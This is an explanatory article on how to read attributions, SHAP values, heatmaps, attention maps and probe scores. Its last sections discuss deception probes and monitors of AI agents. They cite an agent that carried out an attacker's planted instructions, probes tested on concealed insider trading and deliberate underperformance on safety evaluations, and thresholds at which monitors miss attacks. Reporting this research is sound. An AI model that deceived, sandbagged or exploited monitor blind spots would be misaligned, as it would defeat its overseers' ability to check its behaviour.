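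Degrees are an especially confusing unit here because the input is also in degrees. The contributions describe what the network relied on, and those of the high latitudes are close to zero even though these regions warmed strongly between 1850–1880 and 2022. A reader could wrongly conclude that the regions had hardly warmed, or had added little to the global average. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that the network gave them little weight because their temperatures vary so much from year to year, which makes them poor evidence of the long-term trend.

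In medicine, the choice of baseline affects which risk factors a patient sees. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* explains a model's prediction of a 74-year-old man's risk of dying within fifteen years. When the baseline is the general population, most of his risk comes from his age and sex. When the baseline is other older men, his sex contributes nothing, his age contributes less, and his physical activity counts for much more, because older people are less active on average. The second comparison is more useful for giving him advice, since he can't change his age or sex.

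Even with a sensible baseline, contributions in physical units may not match the physics. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested this with the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that forecasters use as a standard example of chaos. Because the equations are known, the researchers could calculate what a correct explanation of the system should be and compare it with explanations of a neural network trained to imitate the system. The network's typical forecast error was below 1%, but the contributions in its explanations could be furthest from the physical ones where its forecasts were best. An accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that "+0.3 °C" describes the atmosphere and not just the network.

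### The impossibility theorem

Fixing the scale and the baseline still doesn't reveal how a model would respond to a change in its input. Suppose a house is 10 square metres larger than the baseline house and identical in every other way. Three models all value it at $10,000 more than the baseline. By completeness, floor area gets "+$10,000" in all three. Let t be the extra area in tens of square metres, and suppose the models compute the extra value, in units of $10,000, as follows:

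- Model 1: t
- Model 2: 2t − t²
- Model 3: 3t − 2t²

All three equal 1 when t is 1. If the owner adds another square metre, the first model's estimate rises by $1,000, the second's falls by $100 and the third's falls by $1,200.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version of this problem, which appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2024. They consider a user who has to decide between two hypotheses about a model's behaviour near a particular input, such as "raising this input raises the output" and "raising this input lowers the output". The user may apply any rule at all to the attribution scores. The rule's sensitivity is the rate at which it correctly accepts the first hypothesis when that is true, and its specificity is the rate at which it correctly rejects it when the second is true. Somebody who ignores the scores and tosses a coin, weighted or not, has a sensitivity and specificity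 that add up to 1. For complete and linear methods, and a class of models as flexible as neural networks, the worst case is:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing unless the analyst also knows something about the model from another source. For example, if the analyst knows that the model is linear, the sign of a contribution and the direction of the input's difference from the baseline are enough to tell which way the output will move when that input changes.

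The theorem is about what a user can infer from one method's scores, and it applies only to methods that are complete and linear. Surveys sometimes describe it differently. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which would make disagreement between methods unavoidable. That description better fits a result from Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), who prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that one nearly duplicates another. Which of two such features ranks higher is then as random as a coin flip, and they propose averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models.

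The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to Occlusion-1 because the method isn't complete, as the 108 points show. Readers can still use its figure for difficulty swallowing to work out what QCancer would predict if that value were changed to "none". The figure doesn't show the effect of any other change, such as lowering the patient's age from 65 to 60, but running the model again would.

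### Correlated inputs

To compute a SHAP value, software has to estimate what the model would predict if it knew only some of the inputs. There are two common ways of filling in the rest. If S is the set of inputs that stay, they are:

Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The interventional version fills in the missing values from the whole population, while the conditional version uses only people who match on the inputs in S. Suppose the software keeps a patient's age of 80 and leaves out her employment status. The conditional version fills it in from other 80-year-olds, most of whom have retired, but the interventional version may list her as still in school. The two versions agree if the inputs are independent.

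*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simple example in which conditional SHAP assigns a contribution to an input that the model ignores. The model returns its first input, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and ignores its second, which always equals the first in the data. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, which is 0.5, or 50 points, above average. Interventional SHAP gives all 50 points to the first input, while conditional SHAP gives 25 to each.

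Whether this is a mistake depends on what the reader wants to know. Kumar and colleagues point out that an auditor may want to find inputs that act as proxies. If a lending model uses postcodes that closely track race, an explanation that gives race no credit could hide the problem. Janzing and colleagues consider the conditional version wrong for explaining a model, because an input the model never uses can't be responsible for its output.

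The weakness of the interventional version is that it runs the model on impossible records. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset in which the third input is always the product of the first two. Filling in the third from the population breaks this rule, and the model's outputs on the resulting records still go into the scores, even though its training data contained no such cases. They cite Slack and colleagues, who exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated illegally on realistic records but behaved differently on the artificial ones that SHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair.

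Readers can't tell from the label "SHAP" whether a figure came from the conditional or the interventional version. Lundberg and Lee defined the method with conditional expectations, but their general-purpose algorithm estimates missing values as though the inputs were independent, which in effect makes it interventional.

Correlations can also reverse the sign of a contribution. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test, against the doctor's instructions. In their simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, and the glucose reading G is

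G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise. Breakfast has no effect on diabetes here. Yet conditional SHAP values suggest that a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely.

The prediction itself is sensible. Martin and Haufe's formula gives a 96% probability of diabetes for a glucose reading of 125 after a breakfast with a C of 20, but only about 4% for the same reading with a C of 60, because the food already explains the high glucose. Statisticians call a variable with two causes, such as glucose, a collider. Once its value is known, its causes become associated even if they were independent before. In a second simulation, a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes but received negative SHAP values, because the model also knew the patient's blood sugar. *Explainable AI needs formalization*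 reports that integrated gradients and several other popular methods also give importance to inputs that, like the breakfast, have no association with the outcome on their own.

Martin and Haufe propose a modified score, cc-Shapley, that takes the causes into account. They measure the importance of one input as if somebody had set the values of the others rather than observed them. A glucose reading that somebody has set carries no information about breakfast or diabetes, so the false association between the two disappears. Breakfast then gets a score of 0, and glucose keeps its positive score.

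This correction requires a diagram of what causes what, which analysts seldom have, and it assumes that no hidden factor affects several of the variables. It also requires fitting two models for each combination of an input and a set of other inputs. Even then, a cc-Shapley value does not measure the effect of changing the input. In the simulation, diabetes raises glucose but glucose does not affect diabetes, so lowering a patient's glucose would leave the diabetes unchanged. Martin and Haufe rejected a version that would treat every input as set by intervention because it would give glucose and breakfast zero importance, although zero would be the correct value for someone deciding what to change.

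### Effects on the model and effects in the world

Janzing and colleagues would object that the breakfast example sets the wrong standard. A good model does use breakfast to correct the glucose reading, and an explanation of the model ought to report that. They argue that an attribution can be a causal statement as long as it is about the model. Anyone can enter different values and see how the output changes, so the inputs cause the output, whatever the relationships between the real properties they stand for. Janzing and colleagues express this in Judea Pearl's notation, where do(X_S = x_S) means setting the inputs in S to chosen values and Y is the model's output:

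E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The right-hand side is the interventional value function, so computing it requires no causal knowledge of the outside world.

This is a good argument for treating interventional SHAP values as more than associations. Each value is an average of differences between the results of real interventions on the model. Read carefully, "+7 points" for a patient's age means that entering this age instead of a randomly chosen person's raises the predicted risk by 7 points, averaged over different combinations of the other inputs. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because the average doesn't determine how the prediction changes when somebody changes this particular patient's age by a few years.

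Janzing and colleagues say explicitly that their argument applies only to the model's output. In the QCancer example, entering "no difficulty swallowing" lowers the predicted risk by 30.8 points. But difficulty swallowing is a symptom that a tumour can cause, and relieving the symptom would not remove the tumour. The 17.7 points for smoking come from comparing a heavy smoker with a non-smoker, whereas a patient thinking about quitting needs to compare quitting with continuing to smoke.

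In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP library's documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues use simulated data to show that SHAP values can differ from real effects. They generated records for 10,000 customers, trained a model to predict who would renew a subscription, and compared the SHAP values with the true effects, which they knew because they had written the simulation.

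For some inputs, the SHAP values and the true effects differed in direction. According to the SHAP values, customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew. In the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect and encountering one made renewal less likely, but customers who needed the product both reported more bugs and renewed more often. Larger discounts were associated with fewer renewals, although their true effect was slightly positive, because the sales team gave the biggest discounts to the least interested customers. Advertising had no effect, but the model relied on it because it summarized other inputs that did. On a chart, the patterns for bug reports and discounts look odd enough to make an analyst suspicious, but the advertising pattern looks plausible.

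The state of the economy was an exception. Its SHAP values matched its true effect well, because in the simulation it was unrelated to the other inputs and to anything hidden. Dillon and colleagues could also correct the result for advertising with double machine learning, which predicts advertising and renewal from the inputs that influence advertising, then tests whether the unexplained parts are related. They found no evidence that advertising affected renewal. The correction worked because the data included those inputs. The same adjustment would not be enough for discounts, since they depend on how much each customer needs the product, which the company had not measured. To find out what discounts do, the company would have to run an experiment, for example by assigning discounts at random.

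## What do the bright areas of a heatmap or attention map show?

A heatmap colours the parts of an image by their attribution scores, and an attention map shades the words of a text by their attention weights. In both, a bright area shows that one part scored higher than the rest of the same input, but it appears even when nothing in the input mattered much to the output. Software often divides a heatmap by its own highest value, so the top-scoring pixel gets the brightest colour however low its raw score was. Attention weights sum to one, so in a text of ten tokens at least one must receive 10% or more.

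### From raw scores to a coloured picture

Suppose an attribution method scores four regions in each of two images, in log-odds. In image A, the top region contributes 8, which multiplies the odds of the predicted class by about 3,000. In image B, the top region contributes 0.08, which raises the odds by about 8%. This table shows how the scores change under some common display transforms, the steps between a raw score and what appears on the screen.

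| Step | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 8, −6, 1, 0 | 0.08, −0.06, 0.01, 0 |
| Take absolute values | 8, 6, 1, 0 | 0.08, 0.06, 0.01, 0 |
| Clip at a cap for each image (6 and 0.06) | 6, 6, 1, 0 | 0.06, 0.06, 0.01, 0 |
| Divide by that image's cap | 1, 1, 0.17, 0 | 1, 1, 0.17, 0 |
| Or clip and divide both images by 6 | 1, 1, 0.17, 0 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.002, 0 |

Taking absolute values makes strong scores of either sign visible. Clipping lowers every score above a cap to the cap, so one extreme pixel doesn't leave the rest of the picture too faint to see. Dividing the scores then fits them to the available colours. If each image has its own cap, the two pictures come out identical. In both, the region that counted against the class is as bright as the one that counted most strongly for it.

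For colour photographs, many methods give each pixel three scores, one each for red, green and blue, which must first be combined into one. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* compares four ways of doing this. If a pixel's scores are +3, −3 and 0, their mean is 0, their maximum and their largest absolute value are both 3, and their root mean square is about 2.4. The same pixel can be blank or bright depending on the method used, which may not be stated in the caption. The largest absolute value and the root mean square also discard the sign of the scores.

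Colours can preserve the sign. The same paper, which explains classifiers for disease and damage in barley grains, uses red for negative scores, white for zero and green for positive scores, with darker shades for larger scores. A scale that runs from blue for the lowest score to red for the highest has no colour reserved for zero, so a reader can't tell which areas count for the class and which count against it.

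The paper advises dividing the scores of every explanation in a set by the same number. To illustrate this, it prints one explanation of a grain four times, with the scores divided by the explanation's own maximum, its own 99th percentile, the maximum of the whole set, and the 99th percentile of the whole set. Readers can compare the four versions by eye, but the paper does not measure how much the scaling matters.

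De Santis, Campi and colleagues did measure it, in *Visual-TCAV* (2024). Their method draws a concept map, which shows where in an image a network detects something that the user has defined with example pictures, such as stripes. To make maps comparable, they fix two bounds for each concept. The upper bound u is a typical high activation in pictures that contain the concept, and the lower bound l is the same statistic for pictures that don't. They clip each raw value M to this range and rescale it:

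displayed value = (M − l) / (u − l)

They tested this on a classifier trained on pictures that all carried a small tag. For each tag, they drew concept maps for 200 test pictures with the tag and 200 without it. The maps for pictures without the tag should be almost blank. With the fixed bounds, their average brightness was 0.003 for one tag and 0.001 for another, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers instead stretched each picture's map from its own minimum to its own maximum, the averages rose to 0.44 and 0.27. (The classifier did not reliably learn a third tag.)

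Both kinds of scaling outlined the tag about equally well in pictures that contained it, so an analyst who looked only at those pictures would see nothing wrong with per-image scaling. The false brightness appears when there is nothing to find, which is the case that matters most to someone checking whether a model has picked up a forbidden cue.

### A single dark spot can brighten the whole picture

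Min-max scaling also makes every pixel's colour depend on the lowest value in the map. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, studied this in class activation maps, which show where an image activates the features a classifier associates with a class. Researchers use these maps to locate objects without training the network on object locations. If a map runs from −0.1 to 0.4, min-max scaling turns a background value of 0 into 0.2. If one small spot drops to −0.6, the same background value becomes 0.6. Kim and colleagues found such spots in many images. In those images, a threshold that works elsewhere may mark almost the whole picture as the object.

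The choice of scaling can even change which method looks better. On a standard set of bird photographs, Kim and colleagues compared the original class activation maps with a later method, hide-and-seek, which hides random patches of the training images. These are their average localization scores across three network designs:

| Scaling | Original method | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 61.1 | 60.6 |
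| Divide by maximum | 62.4 | 65.4 |
| Subtract a low percentile, then divide by maximum | 64.3 | 67.9 |

Hide-and-seek appears to be no improvement under min-max scaling. An earlier study compared six methods, including the original, using only that scaling, and concluded that the newer methods had barely improved on the original.

### Tests with planted evidence

Even with careful scaling, a bright region may not be the one the model relied on. In ordinary photographs nobody knows for certain which region that was, so Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, altered photographs to control which region was useful. They took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and altered the pictures given one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of the image. Only the alteration could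 then predict the label, so the 70 of their 100 classifiers that reached an accuracy above 95% must have relied on the altered region.

A correct heatmap would put nearly all of its attribution in that region. SHAP came closest of the five methods tested. When the region covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed an average of 69% of the total absolute score there, compared with 40% for a random heatmap. The methods also detected a watermark better than the absence of one. A classifier can learn that a picture without a watermark belongs to the second class, but the heatmap for such a picture would have to highlight an empty corner.

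A bright region can also contain several things. De Santis and colleagues compared a classifier that relied on the tags in its pictures with one that relied on the objects, which were taxis and cucumbers. They showed heatmaps to the AI model GPT-5 and asked whether the tag or the object had mattered more. It answered correctly for 72% of the heatmaps from Grad-CAM and 66% of those from integrated gradients. With Visual-TCAV, which gives a separate map and score for each concept, it was right 98% of the time. The judge was an AI model rather than a person, and "don't know" counted as wrong. Still, the heatmaps mark only a location, so a reader has to guess which property of that location the classifier used.

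### Why attention always goes somewhere

Attention weights come from a function called softmax. For position i, an attention head compares a query vector q_i with a key vector k_j for each token j that it can attend to. With d entries in each vector, the matching score and the attention weight are:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights sum to one. The weights depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 0, 0 and 2 give weights of about 11%, 11% and 79%, and so do scores of −10, −10 and −8. Three poor matches therefore get the same weights as three better ones if the gaps between their scores are equal. Because the weights must sum to one, they can't all be small in a short text.

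A token's contribution also depends on its value vector, which the head multiplies by the attention weight. Suppose token A has a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1, while token B has a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 1. Token A adds a vector of length 0.08, and token B adds one of length 0.2. An attention map would show A four times as bright as B, although B contributes two and a half times as much as A.

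*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern in BERT. Earlier work had shown that BERT gives very large attention weights to the marker that separates two passages, yet changing those weights did not affect its predictions. Across 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia, the marker's vectors tended to be shortest where its weights were largest (rank correlation −0.69), so the two factors largely cancel. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so their weights do not mislead in the same systematic way, though vector lengths still vary.

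BERT's vectors were shorter for common words than for rare ones (a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length), but its attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency. In a German-to-English translation system, the lengths of the weighted vectors matched source words to their translations more accurately than the attention weights did.

Multiplying attention weights by vector length improves an attention map. The product measures how much a head adds at one step, but later layers may amplify, cancel or not use that addition, so the map still doesn't show the effect of removing part of the input.

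### Attention sinks

In current language models, the token that attracts the most attention is often a marker at the start of the text that carries no content. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that such attention sinks are useful to the model. Attention mixes information between positions, and too much mixing over many layers would make the vectors at different positions nearly alike. Softmax forces a head to put its attention somewhere, so a head with nothing to add can put it on the marker with little effect.

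They illustrate this with a head in the first layer of the model Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it, and otherwise it attends to the start marker. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker has the shortest, so the head makes a large change in the first case and almost none in the second. A bright start marker on this head's attention map therefore means the head has almost no effect.

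*One Token Is Enough* (2026), which adds a sink token to another type of language model, sets out the reason mathematically. The length of a head's output cannot exceed the weighted sum of the lengths of its value vectors:

‖output_i‖ ≤ Σ_j α_ij ‖v_j‖

If 95% of the attention goes to a vector of length 0.1 and the rest to vectors of length 1, the output has a length of at most 0.145. The model adds this short output to the vector already at that position, so that vector hardly changes.

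Percentages about sinks are easy to misread. Barbero and colleagues report a figure of 78% for Llama 3.1 405B, which they define as the percentage of heads that give the start marker more than 80% of their attention on average. Their introduction, however, describes it as almost 80% of the attention going to the marker. From that figure alone, the marker's share of all attention could be anywhere from about 63% to 96%. The same measure was 46% for the 8B version of the model and 73% for the 70B version.

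A model can depend on a sink even when the sink contributes little. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the marker always as the first token, then removed it. The sink disappeared, and the models' prediction error rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Removing the marker has a large effect because it forces the heads to attend to other tokens, which have longer value vectors. In Gemma 7B, removing the marker also made the effects of a small edit, such as replacing "greatest" with "best", spread much further through the model's activations.

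Sink vectors are usually short, but not zero. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) examined five models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families. The sink's value vector was typically 0.05 to 0.30 times as long as an ordinary one, and tended to point slightly away from the others. If the sink receives 80% of the attention and a single ordinary token receives the other 20%, the sink's contribution is a fifth the size of the other token's at a relative length of 0.05, and slightly larger than the other token's at 0.30. An analyst has to measure the vectors to know which case applies.

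Sinks also occur in images. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes work that found them on patches with little visual information. Some formed in the part of the model that processes the image, and others in the language model's layers. It also cites an analysis that found sinks carry information about the whole input that shapes the output. A patch of empty background could therefore be bright on an attention map because idle heads attend to it or because it stores information about the whole scene, and its brightness does not show which.

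### Attention to words that determine the answer

Zhou and colleagues also labelled beer reviews positive or negative at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones, so that only these articles could predict the label. Their classifier was right more than 97% of the time, so it must have used the articles, but they received only 8.6% of its attention. Articles made up 7.9% of the words, so equal attention to every word would have produced nearly the same figure.

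In a second experiment, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label. The first classifier put its attention on exactly those articles, which would have made a convincing illustration, but the pattern did not hold in ten more training runs. Across all eleven runs, the informative articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points, although every classifier was more than 97% accurate.

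The classifier was a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a text in both directions and gives each word a vector that also reflects the surrounding words. This probably explains part of the result, because attention to "beer" can pick up information about the "the" before it. Transformers have the same problem because each layer passes information between positions. By the later layers, an attention weight on a word applies to the vector at that word's position, which may hold information from many other words.

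### The debate over attention as explanation

Researchers had argued about this since 2019, when *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace) set two conditions for treating attention as an explanation. Attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Jain and Wallace tested BiLSTM models on tasks such as classifying film reviews and answering questions.

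For the first condition, they deleted one word at a time and compared the change in output with the word's attention weight. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged about 0.3 on film reviews and between 0.05 and 0.14 on messages about baseball and hockey. Attention weights also agreed only modestly with gradients, which measure sensitivity to small changes in the input, averaging 0.37 on the film reviews. This agreement rose to about 0.65 with a simpler network that does not mix information between words, as one would expect if mixing is part of the problem.

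For the second condition, Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the model fixed and searched for different weights that gave the same prediction. In one negative film review, the original attention map highlighted "waste". They found weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the model's output stayed at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They concluded that a reader should not assume the highlighted word was responsible for the prediction.

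In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the evidence on the first condition but disputed the second test. The parts of a model that compute attention weights are trained together with the rest, so replacing the weights by hand breaks the model they were supposed to explain. Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative weights separately for each text. A typical film review has 179 tokens and the classifier returns a single number, so unsurprisingly many sets of weights give the same result. And an explanation isn't false just because another one exists.

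They proposed tougher tests, one of which replaced the learned weights with equal weights for every word. On two sets of news texts, performance barely dropped (from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so those tasks could not settle the question. In their words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Performance dropped further, from 0.775 to 0.706, when the task was to find diabetes in hospital records.

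In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to copy the first one's predictions while using different attention weights. On film reviews, the second model matched the original's performance with clearly different weights, but those weights seemed less informative. When the researchers gave each set of weights to a simple network that processes each word in isolation, the network scored 0.905 on film reviews with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with the second model's weights. On one medical task, however, the second model's weights worked as well as the original's.

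The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which gives a reasonable account of a prediction, from a faithful one, which describes how the model produced it. They argue that attention can provide plausible explanations but warn against treating it as the only faithful one. Neither paper shows that an attention weight predicts how the model's output would change if a word were removed.

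More recent work on transformers strengthens the case against reading attention weights as effects. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by adding a constant to their matching scores before the softmax. This did not change how well GPT-2 and a small LLaMA model used earlier text. A larger LLaMA model may have become worse at it, and the effects on a fourth model roughly cancelled out. These tokens still mattered in other tests, where inserting commas at clause boundaries improved predictions. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens contribute through the information in their vectors rather than through how much attention they receive.

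Their null results are weaker evidence than a reader might infer from the reported 16–24% increase in attention, because that increase is relative. In the small LLaMA model, the average weight on such a word five tokens back rose from 1.12% to 1.39%, about a quarter of a percentage point. They also did not check that attention had increased at the longer distances where they looked for effects, and their largest model had only 3.2 billion parameters.

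*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies instructions not to use a particular word, comparing attention in successes and failures instead of changing it. Where models were most likely to use the word anyway, it received an average of 1.1% of the attention when the model used it and 1.2% when it didn't. "Do not" received 0.6% either way. These averages don't distinguish the instructions that worked from those that failed. Attention maps are still useful for finding where a head draws information from, and for choosing which words to delete in a proper test.

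### Percentages for text and image

Some figures give the text and the image each a percentage of a model's answer. If the percentages come from attention, sinks can distort them badly. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the start marker, 10% to the words of a question and 10% to an image. An analyst who counts the marker as text would report "90% text, 10% image", although the question and the image received equal attention. Sinks inside the image inflate the image's share instead. As noted earlier, they took up to 77% of the attention within the image in some models. If the image received 60% of all attention and sinks took 77% of that, about 46 of the 60 points would have gone to sinks.

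MM-SHAP, Parcalabescu and Frank's measure, avoids this problem because it uses changes in the model's output instead of attention weights. But its percentages are still shares of credit, so "50% image" does not mean that half the answer would remain without the image.

Two models with the same average over many questions can also differ in how they use the text and the image on each question. One might use both equally every time, while another might answer half the questions from the text alone and the other half from the image alone. Both would average 50% text and 50% image. If somebody swapped the pictures, any of the first model's answers could change, but at most half of the second model's could, so counting the changed answers could reveal the difference.

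## Does a probe reading of 0.9 mean a 90% chance?

A probe reading of 0.9 for "deceptive" means a 90% chance of deception only if the probe is calibrated. Calibration depends on how researchers trained the probe and on how common deception is where the probe is used. Readers can easily mistake an uncalibrated score for a reliable probability because researchers train probes to output probabilities.

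### From activation to score

In symbols, a linear probe's raw score in log-odds is:

z = w · x + b

Here x is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The function that converts z to a number between 0 and 1 is called the sigmoid:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts w and b to bring the outputs close to 1 for examples with the property and close to 0 for the others.

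The sigmoid's output always looks like a probability, even when z is the wrong size. Doubling w and b would leave every answer on the same side of 0.5 but change a reading of 0.9 to 0.988. Training can inflate the weights similarly. An activation has thousands of entries, so with only a few hundred examples a probe can often separate the two groups perfectly, and larger weights then push its outputs closer to 0 and 1. Researchers usually add a penalty for large weights, which limits the problem but doesn't guarantee the right scale.

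The reading for an answer also depends on how someone chooses to combine the scores of its many tokens. Suppose 10 tokens of a 200-token answer score +6 and the rest score −3. The average is −2.55, which the sigmoid turns into 0.07, while the highest score gives 0.998. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) designed probes that use the highest-scoring tokens, because averaging can dilute a harmful passage in a long text.

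### Calibration

Researchers often use the expected calibration error to measure how closely readings match the actual frequency of a property. They sort the readings into ranges, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare the average reading in each range with the share of cases in that range that have the property. The error is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each range.

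In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) measured this for probes that detect wrong answers to medical exam questions. They tested four language models and four writing styles, from textbook prose to internet slang. The average error was 0.341, so the readings were off by about 34 percentage points. Platt scaling, which fits a new curve from scores to outcomes on held-out cases, reduced the error to 0.135. But 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style were still above 0.05, the usual limit for calling a detector well calibrated.

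Other linear probes do much better. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports errors of 0.010 or less on four kinds of text, in what it describes as a small-scale analysis. A linear probe's readings are not inherently unreliable, but a reader needs to see the calibration test before trusting them.

The test data also has to resemble the data the probe will be used on. Researchers often test probes on data in which half the examples have the property. Suppose a deception probe is perfectly calibrated on such data, so a reading of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 answer in 1,000 is deceptive in actual use, and nothing else changes, the odds fall by a factor of 999, to about 0.009 to 1, and a reading of 0.9 means about a 0.9% chance. Anyone who knows the new base rate (the share of answers that are deceptive) can correct for it, here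 by subtracting 6.9 from the log-odds.

### Base rates and false alarms

People often set a threshold for a probe's reading and raise an alarm when the reading exceeds it. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and raises false alarms on 1% of honest ones, and 1 answer in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 answers, 100 are deceptive, and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest answers. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or 8.7%, are correct.

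The general formula for this share, called precision, is:

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

Here π is the base rate, TPR is the share of deceptive answers that the probe catches, and FPR is the share of honest answers that it flags. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) applies the formula to detectors of AI-generated media, and warns that an apparently accurate detector can make more false accusations than correct ones. For the deception probe, the results are:

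| Share of answers that are deceptive | Alarms per 100,000 answers | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48,000 | 99% |
| 10% | 10,400 | 91% |
| 1% | 1,940 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1,094 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | about 1,009 | 0.9% |

The alarms are still useful at a base rate of 0.1%. A flagged answer is 87 times as likely to be deceptive as a random one, and a reviewer who reads only the flagged answers, about 1% of the total, will see 95% of the deceptive ones. But an alarm alone is a poor reason to conclude that a particular answer is deceptive.

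False alarms also accumulate when a probe checks the same task repeatedly, as it might at each step an AI agent takes. If the false-alarm rate per check is p and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 5% rate and ten checks, the chance is 40%, as Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. If errors tend to occur together, it could be as low as 5%. A reader who sees "5% false alarms" needs to know whether the rate is per step or per task.

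### What AUROC leaves out

Papers often summarise a probe's performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling a probe's weights doesn't affect it. It also doesn't depend on the base rate, so the probe in the table above would have the same AUROC in every row. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) shows the precision of one defence varying more than tenfold with the base rate, while its AUROC would stay the same.

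A probe can even have a high AUROC while catching no deceptive answers at a usable threshold. If 8% of honest answers score higher than every deceptive answer, and the other 92% score lower than every deceptive answer, the AUROC is 0.92. But if the operator can tolerate false alarms on only 5% of honest answers, the threshold has to be higher than every deceptive answer's score.

Gao found a real case much like this. An AI agent read material containing an attacker's planted instructions, and a probe predicted whether the agent would carry them out. The agent attempted each case ten times. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack. That sample was slightly smaller than the minimum of 40 positive cases Gao had planned to require. On two other monitors, thresholds meant to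 allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% and 20.0%. Monitors that combined activations with the visible text did better on two other benchmarks, with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 and detection rates of 64% and 72% at the 5% setting.

Setting a strict threshold also takes more data than one might expect. Under Gao's method, researchers need at least 59 independent negative cases to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, but one of the experiments had only 23. A monitor that never raises an alarm would have had a false-alarm rate of 0% in that experiment, which could look like a success in a summary.

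Good calibration doesn't imply good ranking either. *HalluScan* (2026) compares methods for detecting false statements made by language models. The best-calibrated method had a calibration error of 0.083, but its AUROC was 0.527, barely above chance. Another method had a higher AUROC, 0.638, but a calibration error of 0.372. A detector that gave every answer the base rate as its score would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help anyone choose which answers to check.

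### Deception probes

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) introduced one of the best-known deception probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) describes its design. The training data consisted of simple factual statements, each used once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict from the activations which instruction preceded the statement. They left out the last five tokens, so the probe might be trained on "The blue whale is the" without the words that would make the statement true or false.

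A reading of 0.9 from this probe estimates the chance that the statement followed the deceptive instruction. It is evidence about deception in other situations only if such deception produces similar activations. Early results were encouraging, with AUROCs above 0.96 on tests involving concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on safety evaluations, among others.

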